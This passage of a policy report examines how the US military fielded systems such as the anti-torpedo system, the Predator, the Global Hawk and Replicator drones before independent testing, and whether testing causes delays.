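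The water was quieter than where the carrier was going, so torpedoes were easier to hear. For safety, the practice torpedoes and interceptors ran deeper than most real torpedoes would. Near the surface, waves and the ship's wake disturb the sound, which makes it harder for an interceptor to find its target. DOT&E later suspected that the practice torpedoes were also louder than most real ones in some circumstances.

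The Navy had also added a highly trained contractor to monitor the displays alongside the software. DOT&E's *SSTD TWS and CAT* for fiscal 2015 attributed most of the system's ability to detect torpedoes to these specialists. Contractors also sailed with the carriers, so the trials fairly represented who would operate the system on its first deployments, but they were poor evidence of how well the automated detection worked without expert help.

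The trials provided even less information about false alarms. The test areas offered fewer chances for confusion than the waters where the carrier would operate, and the crew followed a script that let them concentrate on torpedoes. Nobody could tell from these trials how often the system would raise false alarms on deployment. If, for example, it raised one a day in busy waters, the crew would face about 270 over a nine-month deployment, probably without encountering a real torpedo, and might learn to ignore the alarms.

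A later deadline would have solved only some of these problems. The safety limits would also have applied to a longer test, although DOT&E suggested ways around them, such as using ships with shallower drafts.

The schedule caused more obvious problems the following year. The Navy planned nine trials in November 2014, before the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* deployed, but completed only three, partly because of bad weather. Even three successful trials would have been consistent with a failure rate of 63%. The active sonar broke down, and the Navy lacked the time and resources to finish it before the ship left in March 2015. That month, DOT&E reported that the system had not demonstrated an effective capability against realistic torpedo attacks.

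#### How deployment slowed development

The Navy hoped that the deployments would supply the data missing from the trials. The deployments helped to identify some sources of false alarms, but crews rarely put the towed cable in the water because the carriers' routes and operations limited its use. No enemy fired a torpedo at the carriers, so the deployments provided no direct evidence of whether the system could stop one.

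Deployment also took equipment and people away from development. The Navy sent the prototype cables to departing carriers, which left the company working on detection without a complete system to test. The same Navy staff and contractors had to build the equipment, install it, support it at sea and develop the next version. The Navy postponed the first full capability from 2018 to 2022, and DOT&E blamed early fielding for a delay of three to four years.

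A trial in July 2016 supports this explanation. The developers used parts that the Navy had removed from carriers after deployments. According to DOT&E's *SSTD TWS and CAT* for fiscal 2016, the equipment completed 64 hours of active sonar and 11 launches without a hardware failure, and a group of interceptors stopped a group of practice torpedoes. The scenarios were still highly structured, but the developers recorded a large amount of data.

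Testing went less well in October 2017, when problems with the practice torpedoes, test equipment and interceptors kept the Navy from following the plan that DOT&E had approved. DOT&E's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System* reports that the interceptor has some ability to defeat a torpedo, but that its reliability is uncertain and its lethality untested. Earlier warhead tests had suggested that the interceptor should destroy some kinds of torpedo if it exploded close enough. DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether the system was effective or suitable.

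The Navy suspended development in September 2018 and planned to remove the equipment from its carriers between fiscal 2019 and 2023. Five carriers had it when the Navy suspended development, according to The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers* (2019). The article reports more than $760 million in funding for the wider torpedo defense program, which also includes decoys.

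The first deployment was defensible. A carrier with decoys and a weak interceptor is probably no worse off than one with decoys alone, as long as its commander doesn't take extra risks. The later deployments were harder to justify, because the Navy already knew that deployments produced little data and delayed the developers.

### The Predator

The Predator is much better evidence for using a system early. It is a slow propeller aircraft that can stay up for about 24 hours and send live video to commanders. It first flew in June 1994 as a demonstration project, and the military used it over Bosnia the following year. In 1999 it flew more than 50 sorties to help find targets in Kosovo, according to the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2001).

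The Air Force's operational testers did not run the full test until October 2000. DOT&E judged the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable" in its *Annual Report FY2001* (2002). By then the Air Force had bought all 12 of its planned systems, each with four aircraft.

The office had several reasons. Even mild bad weather, such as rain, limited the aircraft, and its target-location errors were about twice the permitted size. At 400 nautical miles, it could probably have kept watch about 60% of the time, short of the required 75%. It needed preventive maintenance every 19 hours on average, but continuous coverage required flights of at least 20 hours.

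Weather and range restrictions reduced the test's flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned. The crews also trained regularly over the same ranges, so they met few surprises. DOT&E still considered the test adequate to support its conclusions.

People who used the Predator in Afghanistan were more positive. An Air Force general who had read the test report told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) that the aircraft was "working well with us". DOT&E had already offered the explanation that commanders used the Predator within its known limits and that operators had found ways to work around many of its faults. The Air Force's own testers saw the same problems but considered them less serious than DOT&E did, and rated the aircraft effective and suitable, with reservations.

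#### Faults that cost aircraft

By the end of October 2001 the Air Force had received more than 60 Predators and lost 19, in accidents or over enemy territory. An Air Force official told the magazine that most had gone down over enemy territory, but some of the other losses involved weaknesses found in the test.

At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan campaign by early 2002, two because ice formed on their wings in clouds. A Predator could in theory fly above bad weather, but its cameras took poor pictures from that height, so crews flew lower, where ice forms. Two of the faults in DOT&E's report, the limited cameras and the vulnerability to weather, made each other worse.

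A de-icing system already existed, but commanders banned it from the October 2000 test after the program office found an unsafe flight profile. The Air Force started using the system on deployments after the test, but did not say whether the aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan had carried it.

The satellite link that controlled the Predator also sometimes failed, which may have contributed to one or more losses. DOT&E had criticized a different system, the radio communications relayed through the aircraft, so these failures are weaker evidence that the test predicted the crashes. Inside Defense later reported that Air Force investigators had traced several crashes of Predators and their successor, the Reaper, to lost communication signals.

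Human error caused about half of Predator accidents, according to Canada's defense research agency (DRDC, 2008). DOT&E had found the system hard to learn and not user friendly, which may have contributed to these errors.

These losses were bearable because the aircraft was cheap and had nobody on board. The 19 lost Predators cost about $2.5 million each, or $48 million in total, roughly the price of one Global Hawk. Pentagon officials called such drones "attritable", meaning the military could accept losing some of them, especially when the alternative was to risk a pilot.

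#### Faults that mattered less

Other shortcomings had little to do with the Predator's eventual use. The requirements called for continuous coverage of distant areas, support for search and rescue, and operation by crews in chemical protective gear. In Afghanistan, commanders found the Predator most useful for watching places that other intelligence had already identified and for helping to attack them. Predators sent live video straight to AC-130 gunships, whose crews could study a target before arriving.

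Lasers also made the errors in target location less important. At the end of the Kosovo war, the Air Force fitted some Predators with lasers that mark targets. A laser-guided weapon steers toward the marked spot, so it doesn't need precise map coordinates.

The Air Force then armed the Predator with Hellfire missiles. In trials in 2001, 12 of 16 missiles scored direct hits on old tanks. The team ran out of money before it could try moving targets. The Air Force described this work as experimental and did not give DOT&E the results. The Predator therefore went into combat as an armed aircraft without an independent test of that role.

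The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board credited the armed Predator with "significant armed reconnaissance benefits", especially against targets that required a quick response. But the number of aircraft lost doesn't fully measure the risk, because a mistaken strike could kill people on the ground.

The Air Force later planned a total of 288 Predators, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Implementation of the Predator/Sky Warrior Acquisition Decision Memorandum Dated May 19, 2008* (2010). The audit gives March 2005 as the date of initial operational capability, when a service considers a system ready for regular use. That was about ten years after the Predator's first combat missions.

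DOT&E was right about the faults, but a single verdict on whether the aircraft met a fixed list of requirements was a poor guide to whether commanders should use it. If they had treated the verdict as a ban, troops would have lost a very useful source of information. Thomas Christie, the office's director, recognized the general problem in the introduction to the same annual report. He wanted the office to report what a system could do so far, instead of only passing or failing it at the end of development.

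Combat use did not automatically correct the faults. Assessments between 1995 and 2000 had found many of the problems that reappeared in the full test, but the developers had left many uncorrected. The larger Reaper did better. In March 2009 DOT&E judged it suitable and effective for strikes, but could not assess how well it searched for targets because its radar was not yet properly integrated.

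### The Global Hawk

The Global Hawk, a much bigger drone that takes images of wide areas from around 60,000 feet, also began as a demonstration project. Drezner and Leonard (2002) counted 63 flights and 737 flying hours from its first flight in February 1998 in *Innovative Development*, a study for the Air Force. These flights helped future users work out what they needed from the aircraft.

The project was short of trained staff and spare parts, however, and overwork appears to have contributed to a taxiing accident. Mission planning was also slow. The contractors knew from the start that regular operations would need a much better planning system, but the program chose not to pay for one because the demonstration did not require frequent flights.

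In February 2001 DOT&E judged the Global Hawk potentially effective and potentially suitable but asked for improvements in several areas, including mission planning and reliability. Late that year the deputy secretary of defense ordered the program to speed up, and the Air Force sent at least two of the drones to the Afghan campaign. One crashed, apparently not because of enemy fire.

#### Combat before testing

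One Global Hawk flew 16 combat missions in the Iraq war between March 8 and May 2, 2003. The Air Force did no operational testing of the drone that fiscal year, according to DOT&E's *RQ-4A Global Hawk Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*. Flight tests had to compete with operations for people and equipment. The Air Force had rushed new camera units to the war in Afghanistan and kept them there, which delayed the upgrade testers were waiting for.

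In 2002 the Pentagon also sped up purchases, raising the number of aircraft in low-rate production from six to 19. This committed the Air Force to more than a third of the planned fleet of 51 before the full operational test.

GAO found that the faster program left gaps in what the Air Force knew about the aircraft. In fiscal 2005 DOT&E recommended a "fly-before-buy" strategy for the remaining purchases. In 2006 GAO advised the Pentagon to limit production until the program had demonstrated a complete, integrated system. The Pentagon disagreed, saying it was already managing the risks.

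#### The 2010 test

The Block 30 version, which carries cameras, radar and equipment for intercepting signals, reached its full test about three years late. In fiscal 2009, DOT&E warned that the Air Force would have bought nearly all of its Block 20 and Block 30 aircraft before the test was complete. The Pentagon later cut the planned number of Block 30s from 44 to 31, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Global Hawk postured for success*.

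DOT&E's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011) describes a drone that took good pictures but broke down too often. The test ran from October 4 to December 14, 2010, with four aircraft. The Air Force wanted three aircraft to provide near-continuous coverage, which it defined as effective coverage for at least 55% of a 30-day period. In a simulation based on the test data, they provided effective coverage for 27% of the period.

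In an actual week of intensive flying, with normal access to spare parts, three aircraft achieved 39%. Even at a slower pace of up to three flights a week, the drones provided only 42% of the coverage time commanders had requested.

The main cause was the failure of important parts, which quickly used up the spares. Incomplete repair manuals and poor training also slowed the mechanics, who relied heavily on contractors. Planning a new mission took four weeks, almost ten years after DOT&E had asked for improvements in planning.

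The signals equipment did worse than the cameras. The testers transmitted 10,719 communications signals, and the equipment detected 3,601. It produced only 14 estimates of a transmitter's location, seven of which were correct.

The Air Force's own testers largely agreed this time. According to Military Periscope (2011), they rated the drone "effective with significant limitations" and not suitable.

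Sixteen missions in eight weeks could not have revealed the main weakness, because flying one aircraft twice a week is very different from keeping three aircraft on near-continuous watch. The combat flights showed that the drone could be useful in a war, but not whether the Air Force could rely on it for the job it was buying the fleet to do.

#### Repairs without a full retest

In early 2011, before DOT&E published its findings, the Air Force deployed Block 30 drones to bases in three regions. *Global Hawk Block 30 Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Results* (2011), a reply to the findings, called the test a "snapshot in time". This was fair, since the Air Force had already started work on repairs.

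The Air Force revised its list of essential spares and began replacing unreliable parts. DOT&E's *Global Hawk* reports that updated simulations, which included operational data up to August 2011, projected that coverage would rise from 27% to about 45% as spare parts arrived, still below the requirement.

In November 2010 the Air Force answered an urgent request by sending two drones of a related version, the Block 20, to the Middle East to relay communications between units. It had tested them briefly that September. DOT&E then evaluated them using data from their first six months in service. The relay equipment worked well, but the two drones at first provided only 36% of the coverage requested. Better parts and repairs, along with rules that let the drones fly with some failed navigation equipment, raised this to about 50%.

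Testing after the repairs was still useful. The Air Force began operational tests of the next Block 30 upgrade in July 2011 and stopped them in August because of a serious fault in the software that controls the aircraft. Developmental testers had already found the fault but underestimated its effect on real missions.

The Air Force then proposed, in its fiscal 2013 budget, to end Block 30 production and retire the existing aircraft, and program officials cut back on testing. The fiscal 2015 budget restored the drone's funding. By then the Air Force had corrected most of the reliability problems, according to DOT&E, but it had not run a comprehensive test to confirm that it had fixed all the major faults.

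### When early use teaches

Early use had very different results in these cases:

| | Anti-torpedo system | Predator | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use before the full operational test** | Over four years, and the test never took place | About five years | About nine years |
| **Reversibility** | Removing it from carriers would take years | Easy to ground or replace one aircraft | Easy to ground one aircraft, but much of the fleet already bought |
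| **Stakes of a failure** | A carrier and its crew | A cheap aircraft, or people near a strike | An expensive aircraft, or a gap in surveillance |
| **Data from use** | Very little | Plenty, on most flights | Plenty on images and breakdowns, little on continuous coverage |
| **Action on testers' findings** | Arming device fixed, but several test recommendations still open in 2016 | De-icing added, but many early findings ignored | Most reliability faults fixed after 2010, without a full retest |

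The most important difference is how often each system had to do its main job. A Predator sent video on almost every flight, and commanders could immediately see whether the picture was good. The anti-torpedo system had to work only if someone attacked the ship. A deployment without an attack doesn't show whether the interceptor works, so even 20 years of such deployments would not replace a realistic test.

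Frequent use can also be misleading if it excludes difficult conditions. Predator crews who sensibly avoided bad weather had a better record than if they had flown in everything, but that record was weak evidence of how the aircraft would perform in a campaign that required flying in bad weather. Testers can deliberately include the conditions that commanders try to avoid.

The conditions must also resemble normal service. The Global Hawk completed 13 of 14 planned flights during a deployment to Australia in 2001, but the contractors' engineers were in the control station for every flight, and the drone had experimental software for Australian needs. DOT&E therefore found it hard to draw conclusions about how the Air Force would normally operate the drone. The office also lacked much of the raw data at first.

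Someone also has to act on the data. The Air Force had evidence of many of the Predator's faults for years but did not correct them. The relay drones improved after their first months in service because the Air Force tracked how much coverage they provided and had the parts and money to address the breakdowns.

Finally, early use can reduce the testing it was supposed to supplement. The Navy sent prototype cables to sea that the developers still needed, and the Air Force sent Global Hawk cameras to war that the testers needed. Reserving spare equipment for testing would have reduced this conflict but raised the initial cost. The Predator's low price made it easier to replace losses and keep flying.

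If the military learns nothing from using a system early, how much that matters depends on what is at stake and how easily the decision can be reversed. The military can send a few cheap drones on missions and withdraw them if they perform poorly. Buying most of an expensive fleet is harder to undo, even if each flight goes well. With the anti-torpedo system, the first clear evidence of failure could have been a torpedo hitting a carrier.

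### The limits of three cases

These three systems are not a representative sample. They have unusually long public records, partly because the test office oversaw them, which it does not do for most small urgent programs. The Predator is also an obvious choice for a counterexample because it became famous, while an equally untested drone that failed quietly would be harder to find.

The Global Hawk began in the same program as another drone, DarkStar, which crashed on its second flight in April 1996. A second aircraft flew for a total of six hours before the Pentagon canceled DarkStar in January 1999. DarkStar never reached troops, so it does not appear in a comparison of systems used early. Looking only at drones that entered service makes drone development seem more successful than it was.

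The results also depend on how strictly one defines success. Users praised the Predator, but DOT&E failed it, and the anti-torpedo system never faced a real attack. If only the Predator counts as a clear success, the success rate is one in three. Even if the three systems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of systems used before their full tests would run from about 1% to 91%.

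A better study would follow every system fielded early in a given period, including the forgotten ones. It could start with the test office's early fielding reports, but outsiders could not easily use them. For example, the office classified its reports on the anti-torpedo system and published only short summaries.

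## Replicator and the drone programs that followed

Commanders sent the Predator and the Global Hawk to war early because they wanted those particular aircraft, but Replicator began with a deadline, set before the Pentagon had chosen any systems. On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the US military would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to help offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Hicks and Sherman, a former Pentagon speechwriter, write in *Move Fast and Scale* that the small team behind the plan kept it quiet until the speech so that nobody in the department could delay or weaken it.

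### From thousands to hundreds

Replicator had a budget of about $1 billion, split roughly equally over two years. The military services nominated systems that were already in their budgets or close to production, and the regional commands said what they needed. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023 and the second in the summer of 2024.

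Choosing equipment to match a military need normally takes one to two years, and the Replicator team did it in about four months. Much of the time saved came from reducing paperwork. Officials confirmed requirements together on a secure call instead of following the usual practice of passing a memo from office to office. Hicks said in a speech that "this isn't building fighter jets before the design is done".

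The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that three of the about a dozen Replicator systems were still in development when officials selected them, according to a summary by DroneXL, a drone news site. The Pentagon also bought uncrewed boats from BlackSea Technologies before learning that they lacked the range for many missions in the Pacific.

By the deadline, troops had received hundreds of drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who ran the program until early summer 2025, said thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". The exact target is secret. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they don't know whether the program met its goal on time or later.

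Officials and executives gave The Washington Times (2025) several reasons for the shortfall, none of which involved independent testing. Some blamed slow contracting or the choice of young companies that had only prototypes. Others blamed wildfires in California or a new administration that at first gave the program low priority.

With the date fixed, the number of drones was one of the things that fell short. This is partly reassuring, because officials could have come closer to the target by accepting more systems that weren't ready. But the date may also have affected which version troops received. People familiar with the program told The Wall Street Journal that the Army turned down a newer model of the Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on its target, because waiting for it would have caused delays. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said it had greatly improved the drone's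 resistance to jamming after its experience in Ukraine.

### The two boat accidents

#### June 2025: the towed boat

The most detailed account of the first accident comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. On June 23, 2025, support vessels were towing several of BlackSea's 16-foot boats, called GARCs, out of a harbor in southern California. Replicator was mainly testing two programs that day that let the boats steer themselves, one written by the defense company L3Harris and the other by its competitor Anduril.

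The boats' engines were in neutral, and their autonomous mode was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. An operator on the dock then mistakenly sent one boat a command that removed the safety lock on that mode. The L3Harris software, which was set to keep the boat 80 meters from every other object, came on while the boat was still tied to the vessel towing it.

The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of it. The towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water, and the drone turned and headed back toward the captain. A second captain steered another boat into the drone's path, and the crew of a third towboat pulled the first captain out. The episode took about three minutes. The rescued captain declined medical attention.

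According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. A person with direct knowledge of both boat accidents told Reuters they were caused by software failures as well as human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

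The broader explanation is more convincing because someone will eventually press the wrong key, and a boat that one mistaken message can set in motion while it is under tow also has a design fault. Engineers addressed that fault by adding a physical button that blocks such commands and making the boats clearly display their current mode. The Navy also halted the activity for a safety review, and the competing companies agreed to share safety lessons.

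More test runs of the same kind might not have exposed the fault sooner, because it appeared only when someone made a particular mistake. Testers could have looked for it directly by sending each possible wrong command to a boat tied to the dock.

#### July 2025: the collision

The second accident happened the next month, in a Navy test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stopped unexpectedly, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another struck its starboard side at speed, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stationary boat from the footage as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the moving one as a GARC.

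The published accounts do not establish why the moving boat failed to avoid the stationary one, or whether engineers have since fixed the problem. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Each boat might have passed if tested alone, since the accident required one to stop in the other's path.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain why, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product. Reuters reported no similar pause for BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month under Navy commitments of at least $160 million. The Navy's office for buying drone boats came under review because of a series of setbacks, but its commander had already lost the job over an unrelated complaint.

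### Other failures

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's software. The boats rejected their commands and sat idle, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them in. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected and checked the software's settings, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

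Anduril also makes two aircraft that the Pentagon chose for Replicator, the Altius drone and the Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter. A Ghost X fell out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. That November, two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet. On the same day, the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract to buy more, DroneXL (2025) reported.

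Officials must have settled that contract before the crashes, though the timing looks bad. It matters more whether the results could still have changed the order, and this is not clear from the public record. Anduril calls the Altius battle-ready and says it has sent hundreds to Ukraine. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that they had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Reuters reported. Combat use is valuable evidence, as it was for the Predator. But a company's total of successful strikes is little evidence of reliability unless the company also publishes how many drones it used to achieve them.

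Other equipment failed in an August 2025 exercise in California, near Replicator's deadline. The steering on a BlackSea boat broke and the boat drifted away, a technical problem delayed the launch of an Anduril drone, and software on several boats failed to recognize objects correctly.

### How much the failures prove

Most of these failures happened in tests or training, where they do the least harm. If testers had reported no failures, the tests would probably have been too easy. The June accident led to a cheap and sensible fix before anyone sent the boats into combat. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the drone tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach", and some failures are normal with that approach.

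The accounts also give no failure rates, and the Navy has not published the number of outings. Two accidents in 20 outings would be alarming, but two in 2,000 might be acceptable for an experimental boat. Many of the details come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have an interest in a rival product or a different program. Journalists also hear more about capsized boats than about uneventful outings.

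The dates are better evidence of a problem. The towed boat ran out of control about two months before Replicator's deadline, and the software was still misidentifying objects in the month of the deadline. BlackSea had already delivered more than 100 boats, so any serious fault that testers found at that stage would require repairs across the fleet as well as a design change.

Sailors do not necessarily depend on the boats that have been delivered, however. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025), updated on August 27, describes the Navy as still "experimenting" with the boats. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. This caution limited the harm that immature software could do.

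The failures are therefore good evidence that some systems were immature close to a fixed date, but much weaker evidence that untested drones reached users and then failed. That could have happened, since Allen said some drones went to troops "not just for exercises", according to MeriTalk. However, no public study tracks how those drones performed in service.

### Who tested the Replicator systems

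It is unclear whether the test office had any Replicator system on its oversight list. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a briefing for lawmakers, covers the program's cost, technical risks and secrecy without mentioning the office. Hicks and Sherman mention testers mainly as one of many groups that programs had to satisfy, each able to block a system but not to approve it alone.

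The law probably did not require the office to be involved. Even if the Pentagon had spent Replicator's entire $1 billion on buying a single system, that would have been about a third of the procurement threshold for a major program at the time. The money was spread over a dozen systems, so each fell far below the threshold. The director could still have added any of them to the list.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined the program independently. DOD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024) announced an evaluation of how effectively the services and the Defense Innovation Unit had chosen systems to meet the needs of Indo-Pacific Command. The office finished its report on September 2, 2025, days after the deadline. DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) is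 classified, and the office has not released a redacted version, so outsiders cannot use what may be the best evidence on whether the first group of systems suited their purpose. The report also came too late to affect the original choices.

#### The Defense Innovation Unit's own trials

The Defense Innovation Unit also runs tests. For four days in late June 2025, it tried to jam the navigation and control signals of drones and radios that five companies had brought to a range in Alaska. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reported that most of the systems had never flown outside a laboratory. At first they had trouble following their routes and tracking targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature.

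Several companies improved during the four-day trial. Officials wanted to see this because they were partly testing how quickly engineers could respond to a failure. They also wanted to know whether any of the systems were ready to pass to the services. Four days of testing can reveal an obvious weakness and show whether a company can repair it, but the repaired version gets very few flights.

Small companies rarely have access to a range where they can practice under jamming. Interfering with GPS or radio signals requires approvals under the rules of the Pentagon and two civilian agencies, so these tests are slow to arrange. The unit set up a group in 2025 to look for ways around these obstacles. More range time would help both testers and companies without requiring anyone to give up oversight.

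These trials are independent of the manufacturers but less so of the buyer, because the unit that ran them also had to deliver thousands of drones by a public date. Its staff may judge each drone fairly, but the deadline gives them a reason to want it to pass.

#### The proposed test cell

In May 2024, House lawmakers proposed a pilot program to give the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) its own testing team, called a "test and evaluation cell". The House Armed Services Committee's *Summary of Bill Language* (2024) lists the proposal as a section of the draft defense bill. According to C4ISRNet (2024), the pilot was to last three years from fiscal 2025 and test promising technologies continuously. *CITI mark-up assigns DIU to establish testing and evaluation pilot program* (DiNardo, 2024) quotes the bill's aim of an "alternative testing and evaluation pathway".

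It is unclear whether the cell ever started work. It would have come too late to influence Replicator's selections, since Hicks had approved both groups of systems before fiscal 2025 began. Its testers would also have worked under the director of the unit coordinating the purchases, so the cell could have made testing faster and more frequent, but not independent of the people responsible for delivery.

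### The Drone Dominance competitions

In Replicator, officials chose systems and then worked out the problems. Under the Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's next large drone program, military operators try out companies' drones at a competition called a Gauntlet before the Pentagon places large orders with the winners. It wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027, mostly cheap ones that attack a target and do not return.

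The first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. The second took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 kinds of drone from 19 companies. Eleven entries competed in long-range strikes and 12 in close-quarters fighting. The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 drones from the top five entries in each category, an average of 6,000 each.

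#### What the results establish

The entries averaged about 81 flights each, far more than the three trials the Navy completed of its anti-torpedo system before one of its carriers sailed. If a drone made 81 flights without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below 3.6%. But the results Harper reported omit the number of failed flights, so outsiders cannot calculate this for any real entry.

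Range improved sharply between the first and second Gauntlets. All 11 long-range drones in the second reached 15 kilometers, while only 24% of drones in the first had reached 10. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second Gauntlet put long-range drones in a separate category. But even if none of its 12 close-quarters drones could fly that far, 48% of all entries would have reached 15 kilometers. The drones appear to have become much better in about half a year, and the prospect of a large order probably helped.

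Besides flying 15 kilometers, the drone has to find the right target and hit it, often while an enemy is jamming its signals. The announced results gave rankings for each category but no hit rates or measure of resistance to jamming. It is also unclear whether every long-range flight reached 15 kilometers or each drone did so at least once, which would be much weaker evidence of reliability.

#### Competition and independent evaluation

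A competition has advantages over a test a company arranges for itself. Soldiers handle the drones, all entrants face the same event, and a company that performs badly loses sales. The Pentagon also buys in batches, with another Gauntlet about every six months. If one winner disappoints, the mistake affects one batch of cheap drones rather than most of an expensive fleet, as happened with the Global Hawk.

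A ranking only shows which drones did better than the others, so the best of 11 poor drones would still finish first. An independent evaluation compares a system with what troops need it to do, so it can show that none of the drones is good enough.

Picking the highest score also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 11 drones each make 20 attacks, and each drone has a 60% chance of hitting its target on any attack. By chance alone, the top drone will hit about 77% of its targets on average. If the Pentagon treated that score as the drone's real hit rate, it would expect far too much from the thousands it ordered. Flying the winners again and counting only the new scores would correct this.

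The drones a company delivers may also differ from the ones that won the competition. A company can enter its best examples, and it may have to change parts or suppliers to build thousands. The Pentagon could check for this by flying drones chosen at random from each delivery.

The operators are independent of the companies, but the competition is not independent of the buyer. The Defense Innovation Unit runs the program and is trying to reach a very large purchase target by 2027. Harper's report mentions no outside body that approves the tasks and scoring, which determine what weaknesses count. A Gauntlet is still a better basis for buying than Replicator's selection process was, and it may supply much of the evidence that buyers need for cheap, single-use drones. It could come closer to independent evaluation if the test office reviewed the scoring and published its own judgement of the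 winners.

### The new drone office and command

Two reorganizations in 2026 brought buyers and users closer together. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems and defenses against them. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he said would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a target opening date of October 1, 2027.

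This could solve a problem that auditors found in the urgent-needs programs for Iraq and Afghanistan, where officials often never learned whether their equipment had worked. If the same organization buys and flies a drone, complaints should reach the buyers within days. Its operators will also have a strong interest in equipment that works, because they will be using it.

They will still be judging their own organization's purchases. Owen West directs the Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the competitions, and is also one of two people leading preparations for the command that will buy and use drones, with responsibility for "strategic risk, resources, and scale". An officer who doubts a winning drone may have to raise that concern with the people who chose it, and the test office has had fewer staff to offer a second opinion since the 2025 cuts.

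The Pentagon needs legislation to establish the command. Congress could use that legislation to specify whether the test office must approve the command's test plans and see its raw data, or whether the command will decide for itself how much testing is enough.

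## Whether independent testing is what slows programs down

Officials who want to reduce the role of outside testers often argue that independent testing delays weapons. If it does, cutting it gets equipment to troops sooner, but if the delays have other causes, the military loses test evidence and saves little time.

### The case for speed

In the November 2025 memo that overhauled weapons buying, Hegseth wrote, "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle." A leaked draft quoted by The Washington Times (2025) described speed as the decisive factor in deterring enemies. Aviation Week's *Can Hegseth Transform US Defense Acquisition* supports part of the diagnosis, that officials have too much incentive to pursue performance at the expense of cost and schedule.

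The average wait for a major weapon has also grown, from about ten years in 2019, according to GAO, to about 12 years now. The Pentagon rewrote its rules in 2020 to emphasize speed.

Threats change during a wait that long, and test ranges may not keep up. A long test against outdated threats may be less useful than a short test against current ones. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reports that the test office found in 2012 that the Pentagon lacked the electronic warfare equipment to test the F-35 fighter against current threats. The Pentagon set aside about $491 million for upgrades.

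Faults also cost more to fix when tests find them late. In 1986, the Packard Commission, a presidential panel on defense management, concluded that operational testing came too late and that programs tested prototypes "far too little" (quoted in GAO's *Test and Evaluation*, 1997).

Finally, real use can reveal things that range testing does not, as it did with the Predator and the Patriot air defense system. According to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2014 Update* (2014), the Patriot performed well against simple Iraqi missiles in 2003, as expected from its operational test. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The Army then changed the software to address problems from both the test and the war.

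Most of these arguments support testing earlier, testing against better threats, and learning from use. They justify reducing independent testing only if it causes much of the delay.

### Running tests, fixing faults and waiting

When people say that testing delayed a program, they may mean that the test itself took a long time, that engineers had to fix problems it revealed, or that the program was waiting for a test target or an approval. These causes of delay have different remedies.

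The test itself can be a small part of the delay. The Global Hawk's full operational test took ten weeks, while the decision on full production slipped by more than five years. A four-month final test takes up less than 3% of a 12-year program but a sixth of a two-year one. Managers of fast programs therefore have a stronger case that testing slows them down, but most studies of delay cover slower programs.

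Fixing faults can take much longer. The Army's Precision Guidance Kit is a fuze that uses GPS to steer artillery shells. Its 2007 plan allowed 18 months for development, which the official in charge of approvals acknowledged was "aggressive". DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018) reports that the fuze was 63% reliable in tests in 2009 and 2010, against a planned 87%. Engineers had to change the design, and full production began more than five years late, but shortening the tests would have meant delivering unreliable fuzes sooner.

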